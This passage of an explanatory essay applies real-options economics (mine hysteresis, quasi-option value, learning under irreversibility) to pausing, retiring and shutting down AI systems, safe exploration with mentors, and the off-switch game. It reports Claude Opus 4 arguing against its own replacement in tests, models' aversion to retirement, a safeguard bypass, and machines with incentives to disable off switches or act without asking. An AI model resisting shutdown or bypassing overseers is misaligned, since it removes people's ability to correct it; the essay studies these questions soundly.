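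This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. If the price falls from 1.50 to 1.20, a firm already in the market stays, but a firm outside it does not enter. More volatile prices move the thresholds further apart, because a bad price is then more likely to recover soon. In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) offered the theory as an explanation of behaviour that had looked irrational. Firms often keep operating at a loss for long periods, and they often don't invest until prices are well above their long-run costs.

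The band doesn't always favour carrying on. Weeds (1999), in *‘Reverse Hysteresis’*, modelled a firm whose research project may or may not produce a discovery. The firm should still be slow to start, but once profitability declines it may do best to abandon the research quickly, sometimes while the expected profit is still positive.

### Evidence from gold mines

In a 2002 study in the *Review of Financial Studies*, Moel and Tufano tested Brennan and Schwartz's model on real closures. They collected yearly records of 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997 and searched news stories and company reports for why each mine closed. At least one closure occurred at 213 mines, and only 26 of those reopened. Many of the closed mines had run out of gold or flooded, so the closures that bear on the theory are the 86 that owners attributed to low gold prices. The researchers found 10 reopenings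 for economic reasons.

Between 1988 and 1993 the gold price fell from about $470 an ounce to about $330, and the share of usable mines standing idle for economic reasons rose from 4 to 16 percent. The price then recovered through late 1995, but few mines reopened. When the price fell again, more mines closed, and about 20 percent were idle by the end of 1997.

Moel and Tufano then used a statistical model to estimate how likely a mine was to be open, given the gold price, its volatility, the mine's costs and whether the mine had been open the year before. For an average mine, the chance was 91.5 percent if it had been open the previous year and 16.0 percent if it had been closed. A $10 increase in the gold price raised these chances only to 92.8 and 18.3 percent. Greater price volatility made open mines slightly more likely to stay open, as the theory predicts. This result counts against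 the simpler idea that managers recalculate net present value each year, because that calculation does not include volatility.

Some mines may also have stayed closed because their owners had secretly abandoned them. American owners had a reason not to admit this, since declaring a mine abandoned apparently obliged them to clean up the site. Moel and Tufano therefore excluded 46 mines that had produced nothing for at least two years in a row, and still found strong hysteresis.

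The study is weaker on the cause. It had no direct figures for the cost of closing or reopening a mine, so it used substitutes, such as what the mine had cost to build, and found no relationship between these and whether the mine was open. The data therefore show that a mine's history matters a great deal, but not how much of that effect is due to restart costs.

Managers also had motives that the model leaves out. Among mines that had been open the year before, those owned by a company with several mines had a 65.0 percent chance of staying open, compared with 37.3 percent for a company's only mine. (These figures come from a different version of the statistical model, so they don't match the 91.5 percent above.) Companies were also more likely to keep a mine open if their other mines had low costs. Moel and Tufano suggest that managers dislike laying people off and that profits elsewhere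 can hide a mine's losses. Some of the reluctance to stop may therefore be a mistake, even though it looks like sound option reasoning.

### How reversible is it to stop an AI system?

To apply the rule to an AI system, an overseer needs to know what it would take to restart it. The record of what the system was doing is in its state, not in its stored weights. That state includes the conversation so far, the system's notes and any open files, and a shutdown loses anything nobody has saved.

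Even a pause, which keeps the agent's state, doesn't stop the rest of the world from changing. Suppose an agent is moving customer records from one database to another and deletes each original after copying it. If the overseer stops it halfway, neither database is complete, and other programs may fail or give wrong answers until someone finishes the job. Programmers can reduce this danger with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. They can do less about deadlines, since an agent that was due to file a tax return by midnight can't file on time if the overseer restarts it the next morning.

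Other people's work may also depend on the system. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. The suspension lasted 19 days.

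Nobody had deleted the models, but restarting them was still burdensome. Anthropic first had to train a new classifier, a program that screens requests, to block a technique that researchers at Amazon had used to get around Fable's safeguards. Government testers found that it blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. But it also wrongly flags more ordinary programming work than its predecessor did, so the restored service was somewhat less useful to customers. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Mythos returned only to a group of government-approved US organizations. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its future models before release.

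The stop would have done more damage if customers had had no substitute. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, and McCann quotes a company founder who advises businesses to write a second model into their contracts. A backup reduces the harm from stopping, which makes it easier to justify a stop on weak evidence. Whether this stop was worthwhile depends on how likely serious misuse was. Officials treated the threat as urgent, while Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same software flaws.

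Planned retirements are less disruptive. In *Model deprecations*, its list of current and retired models, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model and names a replacement. After the retirement date, requests to the old model fail.

The company's 2025 promise to keep model weights, which also covers models with significant internal use, makes such retirements more reversible. In the terms of the mining literature, Anthropic mothballs these models instead of abandoning them, and it describes storing them as a low-cost step. Restarting them may cost more. Anthropic estimates that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to their number, which is why it retires them. It kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retirement but made no commitment to do the same for every later model. As of December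 2026 it hoped to make past models public again "at some point". Owners of closed gold mines seldom reopened them, although they could, and stored models may not return often either.

Preserving weights does not seem to be standard practice. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's promise as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and users were still campaigning to save it eight months later. In *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 describes one user's proposal that OpenAI adopt an archive policy for retired models and publish GPT-4o's weights. Others could then run the model at their own expense, so OpenAI would not have to. But publishing weights is itself irreversible, because a company can't recall downloaded copies.

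Anthropic also gives a safety reason for preservation. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, and it sometimes took harmful actions when it had no other way to object. The company hopes that making retirement less final will provoke less of this behaviour. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight's 2026 essay for the research group Anima Labs, objects more broadly to how AI companies retire models. It presents evidence that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to their own retirement. Newer ones are less averse, which Starlight suspects is an unhealthy adaptation rather than a real improvement. If what matters is a model's continued activity, storing its weights without running them preserves only the possibility of that activity.

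### When doing nothing is irreversible too

Failing to act can also cause permanent damage. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, examined a case in which sewage feeds algae in a lake and the trout disappear. Cleaning up the water later may not bring them back, because another fish species may have replaced them. A treatment plant preserves the option of having trout, but the money spent building it is also hard to recover.

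Suppose that a plant costs 2 to build and 4 to run next year. By then the town will know whether a healthy lake is worth 10 or nothing, with equal probability. If the town builds now, it will run the plant next year only if the lake turns out to be valuable, so building is worth

−2 + 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 1.

If the town waits, it will build next year only if the lake is valuable and still alive. Let *d* be the probability that the lake dies in the meantime. Waiting is then worth

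(1 − *d*) × 0.5 × (10 − 2 − 4) = 2 × (1 − *d*).

The town should build now if the lake has more than a 50 percent chance of dying, and wait if the chance is smaller. Waiting keeps the town from wasting the 2 but risks losing the lake.

An analyst who ignored learning would value building at −1 and waiting at 0, and so would never build. Fisher and Hanemann correct this by comparing how much the coming information is worth after each choice. For the town, the information adds 2 to the value of building and 2 × (1 − *d*) to the value of waiting, so the correction in favour of building is 2*d*. In the earlier model of wild land, information was worthless after development because the owner had nothing left to decide, so the correction could only favour preservation. In general, it favours the choice that leaves more room to act on what one learns.

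Climate policy is the best-known case. In 1996 the economist Charles Kolstad analysed two irreversibilities that favour opposite policies. Greenhouse gases remain in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But a country can't easily recover what it has spent on cleaner power stations, which is a reason to wait until it knows it needs them. Robert Pindyck (2000) described these as the "sunk benefits" and "sunk costs" of an environmental policy. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't determine which policy is more cautious. One has to compare how much would be lost for good under each choice and how likely people are to regret that choice when they learn more.

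The same comparison applies to an agent that controls a chemical plant and notices an unexplained rise in pressure. Opening a relief valve would release gas that nobody can recapture, and leaving it shut might burst a tank. If the agent stops, nobody is at the controls and the valve stays shut, so stopping has the same risk as choosing to leave it shut.

### Choices of degree

An agent often decides how much to do as well as whether to act, for example whether to change ten customer records or ten thousand. In 1980 Larry Epstein gave a condition for when the prospect of learning justifies less action now and when it justifies more. *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* (Mäler, 2002) sets out the result. Let *x* be the amount of action today and *J*(*x*, π) the best expected outcome the agent can get tomorrow if its beliefs are then π. The condition concerns ∂*J*/∂*x*, the effect of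 slightly more action today on that outcome. An agent that expects better information should do less today if this effect is a concave function of π, meaning its graph never bends upward, and at least as much if it is convex.

An agent that expects to learn has a range of possible future beliefs, which average to its current belief. By Jensen's inequality, averaging over that range makes an extra unit of action today look worse if the value of that unit is a concave function of belief, and better if it is convex.

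Mäler proves that the usual advice holds if the action is completely irreversible and the benefits of the two periods are separate and show diminishing returns. In that case, an agent that will know more tomorrow should do no more today than an agent that will know less. But if the agent can reverse its action at a cost, ∂*J*/∂*x* is neither concave nor convex, so better information can move today's choice in either direction.

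Expecting to learn more can also justify doing more now. Suppose an agent is changing customer records, and the changes are equally likely to be all harmful or all harmless. If they are harmful, each changed record will cause harm of 10 tomorrow unless the agent changes it back, which costs 4. If the agent expects no news before then, it will plan to change every record back, because 4 is less than the average harm of 5, so each change today adds a cost of 4. If it expects to learn whether the changes are harmful, it will plan to change the records back only if they are, and the expected cost of each change falls to 2. When each further change brings a smaller immediate benefit, an agent that expects no news should stop once the benefit falls to 4, while one that expects to learn the answer should continue until it falls to 2. Learning had the opposite effect in the archive example because,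 without the owner's answer, the agent would have deleted the files tomorrow anyway.

Attitudes to risk can also reverse the usual advice. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed this in 2000 for a society whose consumption today may cause damage later. Better science will help the society respond to the damage, which makes it more worthwhile to consume less now. But better science also means the society expects to be better off later, which gives it less reason to hold back.

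Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this by relative risk aversion, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value they get from a little more, and if γ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. For example, a group has a reserve of 100 units. It can use some today and must put the rest into one of two projects tomorrow. One project will multiply the amount by 4 and the other will leave it unchanged, but the group can't yet tell which is which. The table shows how much it should keep for tomorrow.

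| Relative risk aversion | Kept if the group will not learn which project is better | Kept if it will learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69 | 80 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 44 | 33 |

The prospect of learning makes the group more careful with its reserve when γ is 0.5, but when γ is 2 the group should use up more of the reserve today, even though it can't get back what it uses.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich's condition is that learning favours caution when prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion. Prudence measures how much more a person saves when the future becomes riskier. It equals −*u*‴/*u*″, and absolute risk aversion equals −*u*″/*u*′, where *u* is the utility of consumption and each prime marks a derivative. If γ is the same at every level of consumption *c*, prudence is (γ + 1)/*c* and absolute risk aversion is γ/*c*, so the condition holds exactly when γ is less than 1. Economists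 often use values above 1 for people's consumption. A risk-neutral agent, like the one in the archive example, has a γ of zero, so expecting to be better off later gives it no reason to be less careful now.

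## What if the agent can learn only by acting?

Learning in the archive example is independent, because the owner's answer arrives tomorrow whatever the agent does. In other cases, the agent can get the information only by acting, which economists call dependent learning. A company that wants to know whether there is oil under the seabed has to drill. If it waits ten years, it may still be able to drill, but it will know no more about the oil than it does now.

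### Oil wells and medicinal plants

Freeman's *The quasi-option value of irreversible development* and Miller and Lad's *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, both published in 1984, raised this point about Arrow and Fisher's argument. They showed that if people can learn about the effects of development only by developing, they should develop at least a little now.

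Fisher and Hanemann agreed in their 1985 reply, but they doubted that the case was common. Their example of dependent learning was oil off the coast of California. Exploratory wells can show whether there is enough oil to be worth selling, and drilling them is already a form of development. In most of the cases to which economists had applied quasi-option value, however, the main uncertainty was about what development would destroy. For example, biologists can find out whether a forest's plants have medical uses by studying them while the forest is still standing. A plan to fell the forest may prompt someone to pay for this research, but the felling itself does not provide the information, so for the landowner's decision this is independent learning.

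Fisher and Hanemann added that even when learning is dependent, the right policy depends on how much development it takes to get the information. Freeman had assumed that any development at all, however small, reveals everything. To see what this implies, suppose that the archive's owner has left the company and will never answer. The agent can delete part of the archive today and see by tomorrow whether anyone needed it. Gains and losses are proportional to the share deleted, *f*. If deleting any share reveals the answer, the agent expects 2*f* from today's deletion and 7.2 × (1 − *f*) from the rest, which adds up to

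7.2 − 5.2*f*.

The agent should therefore delete as little as possible. Deleting a single file is worth almost 7.2, compared with 2 for deleting everything now and 1 for waiting until tomorrow without an answer.

Now suppose that a larger deletion is more likely to be informative, and that the chance of learning the answer equals the share deleted. If the agent learns nothing, it will delete the rest tomorrow anyway, since that is still worth slightly more than leaving it. The plan is then worth

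2*f* + (1 − *f*) × [7.2*f* + 1 × (1 − *f*)] = 1 + 7.2*f* − 6.2*f*².

This is highest, at about 3.1, when the agent deletes 58 percent of the archive. The experiment is still worthwhile, but it now involves carrying out most of the action.

Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, argue that the chance of learning often does rise with the amount of development. A deeper well is more likely to show whether there is oil, and cutting down a few trees reveals little about whether a species will die out. In their model, where information can also arrive on its own, the prospect of learning from development can lead a planner to preserve more land, because it often makes partial development the best choice. In the archive example, an agent with no prospect of learning would delete all the files today, since 2 is more than 1.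 When it can learn by deleting, it keeps 42 percent of them for at least a day.

### What anyone learns while an agent is stopped

A stopped agent observes nothing, so it learns nothing. Stopping it has quasi-option value only if someone else, such as the overseer or a later version of the agent, learns something in the meantime and can still act on it.

Suppose the original owner will answer tomorrow, but the agent has shut down. Let *s* be the probability that somebody hears the answer and then deletes the archive if nobody needs it. Since an archive left in place is worth 0, the shutdown is worth 7.2*s*, which is more than the 2 from deleting at once only if *s* is above about 28 percent. Both steps have to happen, so if the overseer has a 60 percent chance of asking the owner and then a 40 percent chance of following up on the answer, *s* is 24 percent and the shutdown is worth about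 1.7.

It also matters what the overseer is unsure about. If the question is whether anybody needs the archive, the overseer can find out while the agent is stopped. If the question is whether the agent can tell a valuable archive from a useless one, the overseer can read its logs or test a copy of it on invented files, much as biologists can study a forest without felling it. But some of its mistakes may appear only when it works on the company's real files, and a longer stop will not reveal those. (The same problem arises in deciding whether to pause AI development, since people may discover some of AI's harms only by using it.)

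### Trials that the agent can undo

An agent that can learn only by acting may still be able to choose an action that it can undo. Instead of deleting the archive, it could move the files to quarantine, a place where nobody can open them but from which the agent can restore them. If somebody needs the files, their programs will fail or they will complain. Suppose that the quarantine costs 1.5, including the work and the inconvenience, and always shows whether anyone needs the archive. The agent then deletes the archive only if nobody does, so the trial is worth

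0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − 1.5 = 6.5.

If the owner will never answer, running the trial now is much better than deleting the archive at once, which has an expected value of 2. If the owner will certainly answer tomorrow, waiting is better still, at 7.2. If the owner may or may not answer, the agent could wait a day and run the trial only if no answer comes. A trial tomorrow is worth 5.7, because deleting the archive later is worth less. Waiting first is therefore better than running the trial now if the owner is more than 53 percent likely to answer.

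Real trials can also miss a need. An archive that the company uses only for its yearly tax return might spend a month in quarantine without anyone noticing. If the trial misses a real need with probability *m*, it is worth 6.5 − 6*m*. A trial that misses half of all needs is still worth 3.5, so a trial doesn't have to be very reliable to be better than deleting without one.

The more serious problem is that a trial may itself do permanent damage. Suppose moving the archive has a 5 percent chance of overwriting the only copy of some other data, worth 100. The expected loss is 5, which leaves the trial worth only 1.5, so the agent would do better to delete the archive at once. The trial is the better choice only if the risk is below 4.5 percent. The agent therefore needs to know something about the dangers of a trial before running it, and may have no safe way to find out.

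Companies face a similar choice when they adopt AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a model by a venture investor, compares full deployment, a small pilot and waiting. The pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of the skills the firm gains from it exceeds its cost. This simple rule works because the firm can abandon the pilot and lose no more than it paid. If a trial might destroy valuable data, the firm could lose more than that.

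### Learning in a world with traps

A trap is a state from which recovery is impossible. Traps are a basic problem for reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns which actions lead to more reward. Trying unfamiliar actions is called exploration. Theorists usually judge such an agent by its regret, the reward it loses compared with some better way of acting. They usually aim for sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

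Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it cannot tell in advance which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result, because the agent gets evidence only by making the one choice that matters. Most of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can always return to any earlier state, or that someone regularly resets it to the start.

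*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens to asymptotically optimal agents without such assumptions. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its behaviour eventually approaches the best possible from its current position. (An environment is computable if a computer program could work out the probabilities of what happens in it.) This requirement is weak in that even an agent in a trap can satisfy it, because nothing else it could do from there would be better.

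Their theorem also assumes that the agent's actual environment never offers close to the maximum reward forever, which they call the No Heaven assumption. Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, which roughly means that the agent eventually has no further recognizable opportunity to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will end up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many of its normal abilities to become unable to destroy itself. A slightly weaker result holds for agents whose performance approaches the optimum only on average over time.

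The proof shows that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it often has the chance to press a red button, but presses it ten times and then never again. Some computable environment fits everything the agent has seen, but would give it the maximum reward forever after an eleventh press. In that environment, the agent would permanently fall short of the optimum. An agent that is guaranteed to do well in every computable environment must therefore press the button again, and the same argument applies after every later press. If each press has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 presses and about a 0.004 percent chance of surviving 1,000.

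The theorem means that designers should not want this guarantee in a world with traps, not that every learning machine will destroy itself. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he could never find out, but he sensibly didn't try.

An agent that weighs the expected gain from exploring against the possible loss may eventually stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is a 50 percent chance that the date never comes. The second action is worth trying at the start because there is a 25 percent chance that it already gives 1. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets 0, the probability that the date will never come is about 99 percent, and another attempt is no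 longer worthwhile. The agent may then miss a better action forever, but being willing to stop exploring can also keep it out of traps.

### When there is nobody to ask

An agent that can safely do nothing is in a better position than one facing Heaven or Hell. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied an agent that receives a series of inputs and either acts on each one or abstains. The reward for abstaining is always 0, while the reward for acting is at most 1 and can be arbitrarily negative. The agent finds out the reward for acting only if it acts.

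The agent starts out knowing that acting is beneficial on one familiar kind of input and that similar inputs have similar payoffs, so the payoff can get worse only gradually as inputs become less familiar. Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary in this setting. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough, an agent that always acts on its first input, as standard methods do, can have an infinite expected loss.

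They also prove that no method, however cautious, can guarantee sublinear regret when unfamiliarity grows with the number of inputs as in this example. Suppose there will be 1,000 inputs, all so unfamiliar that acting on any of them might either gain 1 or lose 999. An agent that never acts may miss a total gain of 1,000, but if it acts even once to find out, it may lose almost as much.

When the inputs come from one fixed distribution, a cautious method does achieve sublinear regret. The agent acts only on inputs within a certain distance of the familiar one, and only where its experience hasn't shown that acting is harmful. The distance is larger for agents that will face more inputs, since they have more to gain from what they learn. The regret guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of features needed to describe an input increases.

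### Asking a mentor

Other researchers give the agent a mentor, a person or trusted program that can show it what to do or act in its place. This goes further than deferral, because the mentor chooses the action. The agent can learn about a dangerous situation from the mentor's demonstration without trying the dangerous action itself.

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent of this kind, called Mentee. It follows its own best plan most of the time and leaves exploration to the mentor. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that the probability of handing over falls to zero and that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. In a simulated 10-by-10 grid, each square had a 20 percent chance of containing a permanent trap, and the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee collected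 more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, while handing over on about 6.7 percent of steps. But the guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee could still walk into a trap while following a plan it wrongly believes is good.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) makes avoiding disaster the agent's objective. At each step, the agent sees an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding an irreparable mistake at that step. The agent's overall chance of avoiding one is the product of these probabilities across all steps, and its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. The agent never observes the probabilities and can learn only by asking. As the number of steps grows, a good method should bring regret towards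 zero while the agent asks on a shrinking share of steps.

They assume what they call local generalization, meaning that advice for one input is almost as good for a similar one. They prove that this assumption alone is not enough. In the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own right answer, so asking about one reveals nothing about the others and the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess may carry only a small risk, but the risks accumulate. With a 0.1 percent risk per mistake, an agent that makes 5,000 mistakes has less than a 1 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

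A guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's way of choosing belongs to a known family of rules that is simple enough to learn. The precise conditions use two standard measures of complexity, the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension. The agent uses a standard learning algorithm, which limits how many mistakes it makes. It also asks the mentor whenever its planned action is one the mentor has never chosen for a similar input, which limits the harm from each mistake. Together, these make both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor approach zero.

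This agent avoids catastrophe but isn't necessarily useful. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the guarantee to agents that also collect reward, in environments with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. Regret here compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent falls into Hell, the difference in reward adds to the agent's regret at every later step. They prove that both this regret and the number of questions the agent asks are sublinear. Earlier work with mentors had achieved this only for environments with finitely many states, where the agent could eventually ask about every state.

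How often these agents must ask depends heavily on *n*, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over *T* steps, the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2) for the 2024 method and (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2) for the 2025 one. The table gives each bound as a share of the steps when *T* is one million. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, so it shows how the bounds change with *n*, not how often a real system would ask.

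| Dimensions | 2024 method | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 37% | 18% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

With many dimensions, almost every situation differs from all earlier ones, so the agent keeps having to ask. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large, and suggest that giving the agent data at the start could greatly reduce how often it asks. The method also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. Reliably detecting unfamiliar situations remains an open problem, and Plaut and colleagues don't consider their algorithm ready for practical use.

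### An agent that expects the worst from anything new

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposed a method that does not need a measure of similarity. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it believe that a reward as low as −*L* is possible, where *L* is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and believes it could lose a great deal. It hands control to a mentor whenever the value it expects from its own best plan falls to −1 or below. It also hands over control at random times to learn from what the mentors do.

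The safety guarantee covers events that a short computer program could recognize, including disasters. If *L* is large enough, the agent's own plan will never cause such an event unless a mentor has already caused it. However, the required *L* doubles with each additional bit of program length, so protection against events that are complicated to describe requires an extremely cautious agent.

The agent also learns to perform at least about as well as its best mentor. The expected number of times it hands over for safety stays below a limit, however long it runs. The random handovers continue, but over *T* steps they take up only on the order of *T*^(2/3) × log *T* steps, a shrinking share.

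The mentor's share of control can take a long time to become small. In the schedule that Ebtekar and Cohen analyse, the agent starts a random handover at step *t* with probability *t*^(−1/3), and the handover lasts ln *t* / (6(1 − γ)) steps. Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. If γ is 0.99, a handover at step one million begins with probability 1 percent and lasts about 230 steps, so the mentor is still in control about 70 percent of the time. That share falls to about 26 percent by step one billion and about 4 percent by step one trillion.

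Nobody can build this agent exactly as described, because its calculations are uncomputable, though Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks might approximate them. The agent treats good and bad novelty alike. The safety rule may prevent it from reaching goals that require better performance than any mentor can achieve. The agent might also create a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

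## Would an uncertain machine let itself be switched off?

A machine that maximises expected value may have a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody built it to care about its own survival. A machine whose goal is to fetch coffee, for example, will fail if someone switches it off on the way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley proposed a remedy based on the value of information. A machine that is unsure what people want, and expects the person at the switch to know better, has something to gain by leaving the switch alone.

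### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a single decision involving a robot and a human. The robot's only aim is to maximise the human's utility, but it doesn't know how much utility its planned action would bring her. Call this amount *U*. The human knows *U*, though she can't write down her preferences in a form the robot could use. The robot moves first and has three choices:

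- It can act at once, without giving the human a chance to stop it. The payoff is *U*.
- It can switch itself off. The payoff is 0.
- It can defer. If the human approves its plan, the payoff is *U*, and if she switches it off, the payoff is 0.

The robot and the human always receive the same payoff, so being switched off is bad for the robot only if it is bad for the human.

Suppose that the human chooses rationally, so she lets the robot act if *U* is at least 0 and otherwise switches it off. Deferral then yields the larger of *U* and 0, so it is never worse than acting at once or the robot switching itself off. It is better than acting at once when *U* is negative, because it avoids a loss, and better than switching off when *U* is positive, because it adds a gain. If the robot thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative, deferral is therefore strictly better than both alternatives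 in expectation.

The robot's incentive to defer is the value of deferring minus the value of its best alternative:

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

The incentive to defer has the same form as the quasi-option value of the undeveloped land, with the human's decision in place of the news about θ. The landowner hears the news and then chooses, whereas the robot lets the human choose, but this makes no difference if the human knows *U* and always picks the better option. For the archive, if the owner's answer is free and immediate, the incentive to defer is 8 − 2 = 6.

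Neth retells an example from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. An AI assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. It believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything between −40 and 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice approves with a probability of 60 percent, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The bookings she would approve add the same amount to both options, so they cancel, as in the bad-news principle. The gain of 8 comes entirely from avoiding the bookings she would reject, which have a probability of 40 percent and an average value of −20.

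Most models of decision-making exclude this incentive because they assume the agent can't learn anything more about its reward. Such an agent behaves exactly the same if its designers replace all the reward functions it considers possible with their average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent with an off switch can learn more, because a press of the switch is evidence about the reward. A designer who uses the average anyway makes the same mistake as the analyst who replaced uncertain future benefits with their averages.

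The button press is evidence only if it depends on *U*. If lightning or a human pressing the button at random might switch the robot off, waiting gives the robot only some chance of *U* and some chance of 0. It would do at least as well by choosing the better of the two itself.

The robot's incentive to defer grows with its uncertainty and shrinks as the action's expected value moves away from zero. Suppose the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. If the mean is 0, the incentive is about 4. It falls to 0.8 at a mean of 10 and to less than 0.1 at a mean of 20. Doubling the standard deviation to 20 at a mean of 10 raises it from 0.8 to about 4.

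A robot needs some idea of what people want to propose anything useful, so designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the human did best when the robot's uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### When the human makes mistakes

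The theorem assumes a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is unlikely to press the switch for a good reason.

Neth shows that a much smaller chance of error can be enough to end deferral. Suppose that the assistant is more confident about the hotel and believes its value to Alice lies between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is now worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If Alice's answer is wrong with probability *e*, asking is worth

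0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 45 − 0.1 × *e* × 5 = 40.5 − 41*e*.

This is less than 40 once *e* exceeds about 1.2 percent. In the archive example, by contrast, waiting for the owner is better than deleting, even counting the loss from a day's delay, unless the owner is wrong more than about 39 percent of the time.

The size of the possible loss explains most of the difference. Let *G* be the probability that the action is good times its average benefit, and *L* the probability that it is bad times its average harm. Acting at once is worth *G* − *L*, and deferring is worth (1 − *e*)*G* − *eL*. Deferring is better than acting at once if *e* is less than *L*/(*G* + *L*), and better than doing nothing if *e* is less than *G*/(*G* + *L*). Both conditions must hold for deferring to be the best choice. The table applies these rules to cases where asking causes no loss.

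| Example | *G* | *L* | Act at once | Ask, with no errors | Asking is best up to an error rate of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 8 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 43% |
| Russell's hotel | 18 | 8 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Neth's hotel | 40.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| Archive, if losing needed files costs 300 | 8 | 60 | −52 | 8 | 12% |

In Neth's example, the hotel is nine times as likely to be good as bad, and a correct rejection saves Alice 5 on average, while a mistaken one loses her 45. An overseer who can prevent only small losses must be very accurate to be worth consulting. In the archive example, a correct refusal saves 30 and a mistaken one loses only 10, so even an unreliable owner is worth consulting.

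If the possible loss is very large, as in the last row, the agent also stops asking for approval, but for a different reason. It can't rely on mistaken approvals being rare enough, so it leaves the archive alone. This may waste storage space, but nobody has to stop the agent. A machine is more worrying when it expects a large gain and little loss.

If the assistant's beliefs are accurate, refusing to ask does no harm on average. At an error rate of 2 percent, asking Alice is worth about 39.7, slightly less than the 40 from booking at once. But Neth worries that the beliefs may be badly wrong. The off-switch game was meant to protect people from machines whose designers had failed to specify the right goal. If deferral depends on the machine's initial beliefs about human preferences, designers have to get those right instead, which may be just as hard. Neth imagines a machine with a plan to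 stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough that people would accept this, and thinks they might give a misleading answer, it may go ahead without asking.

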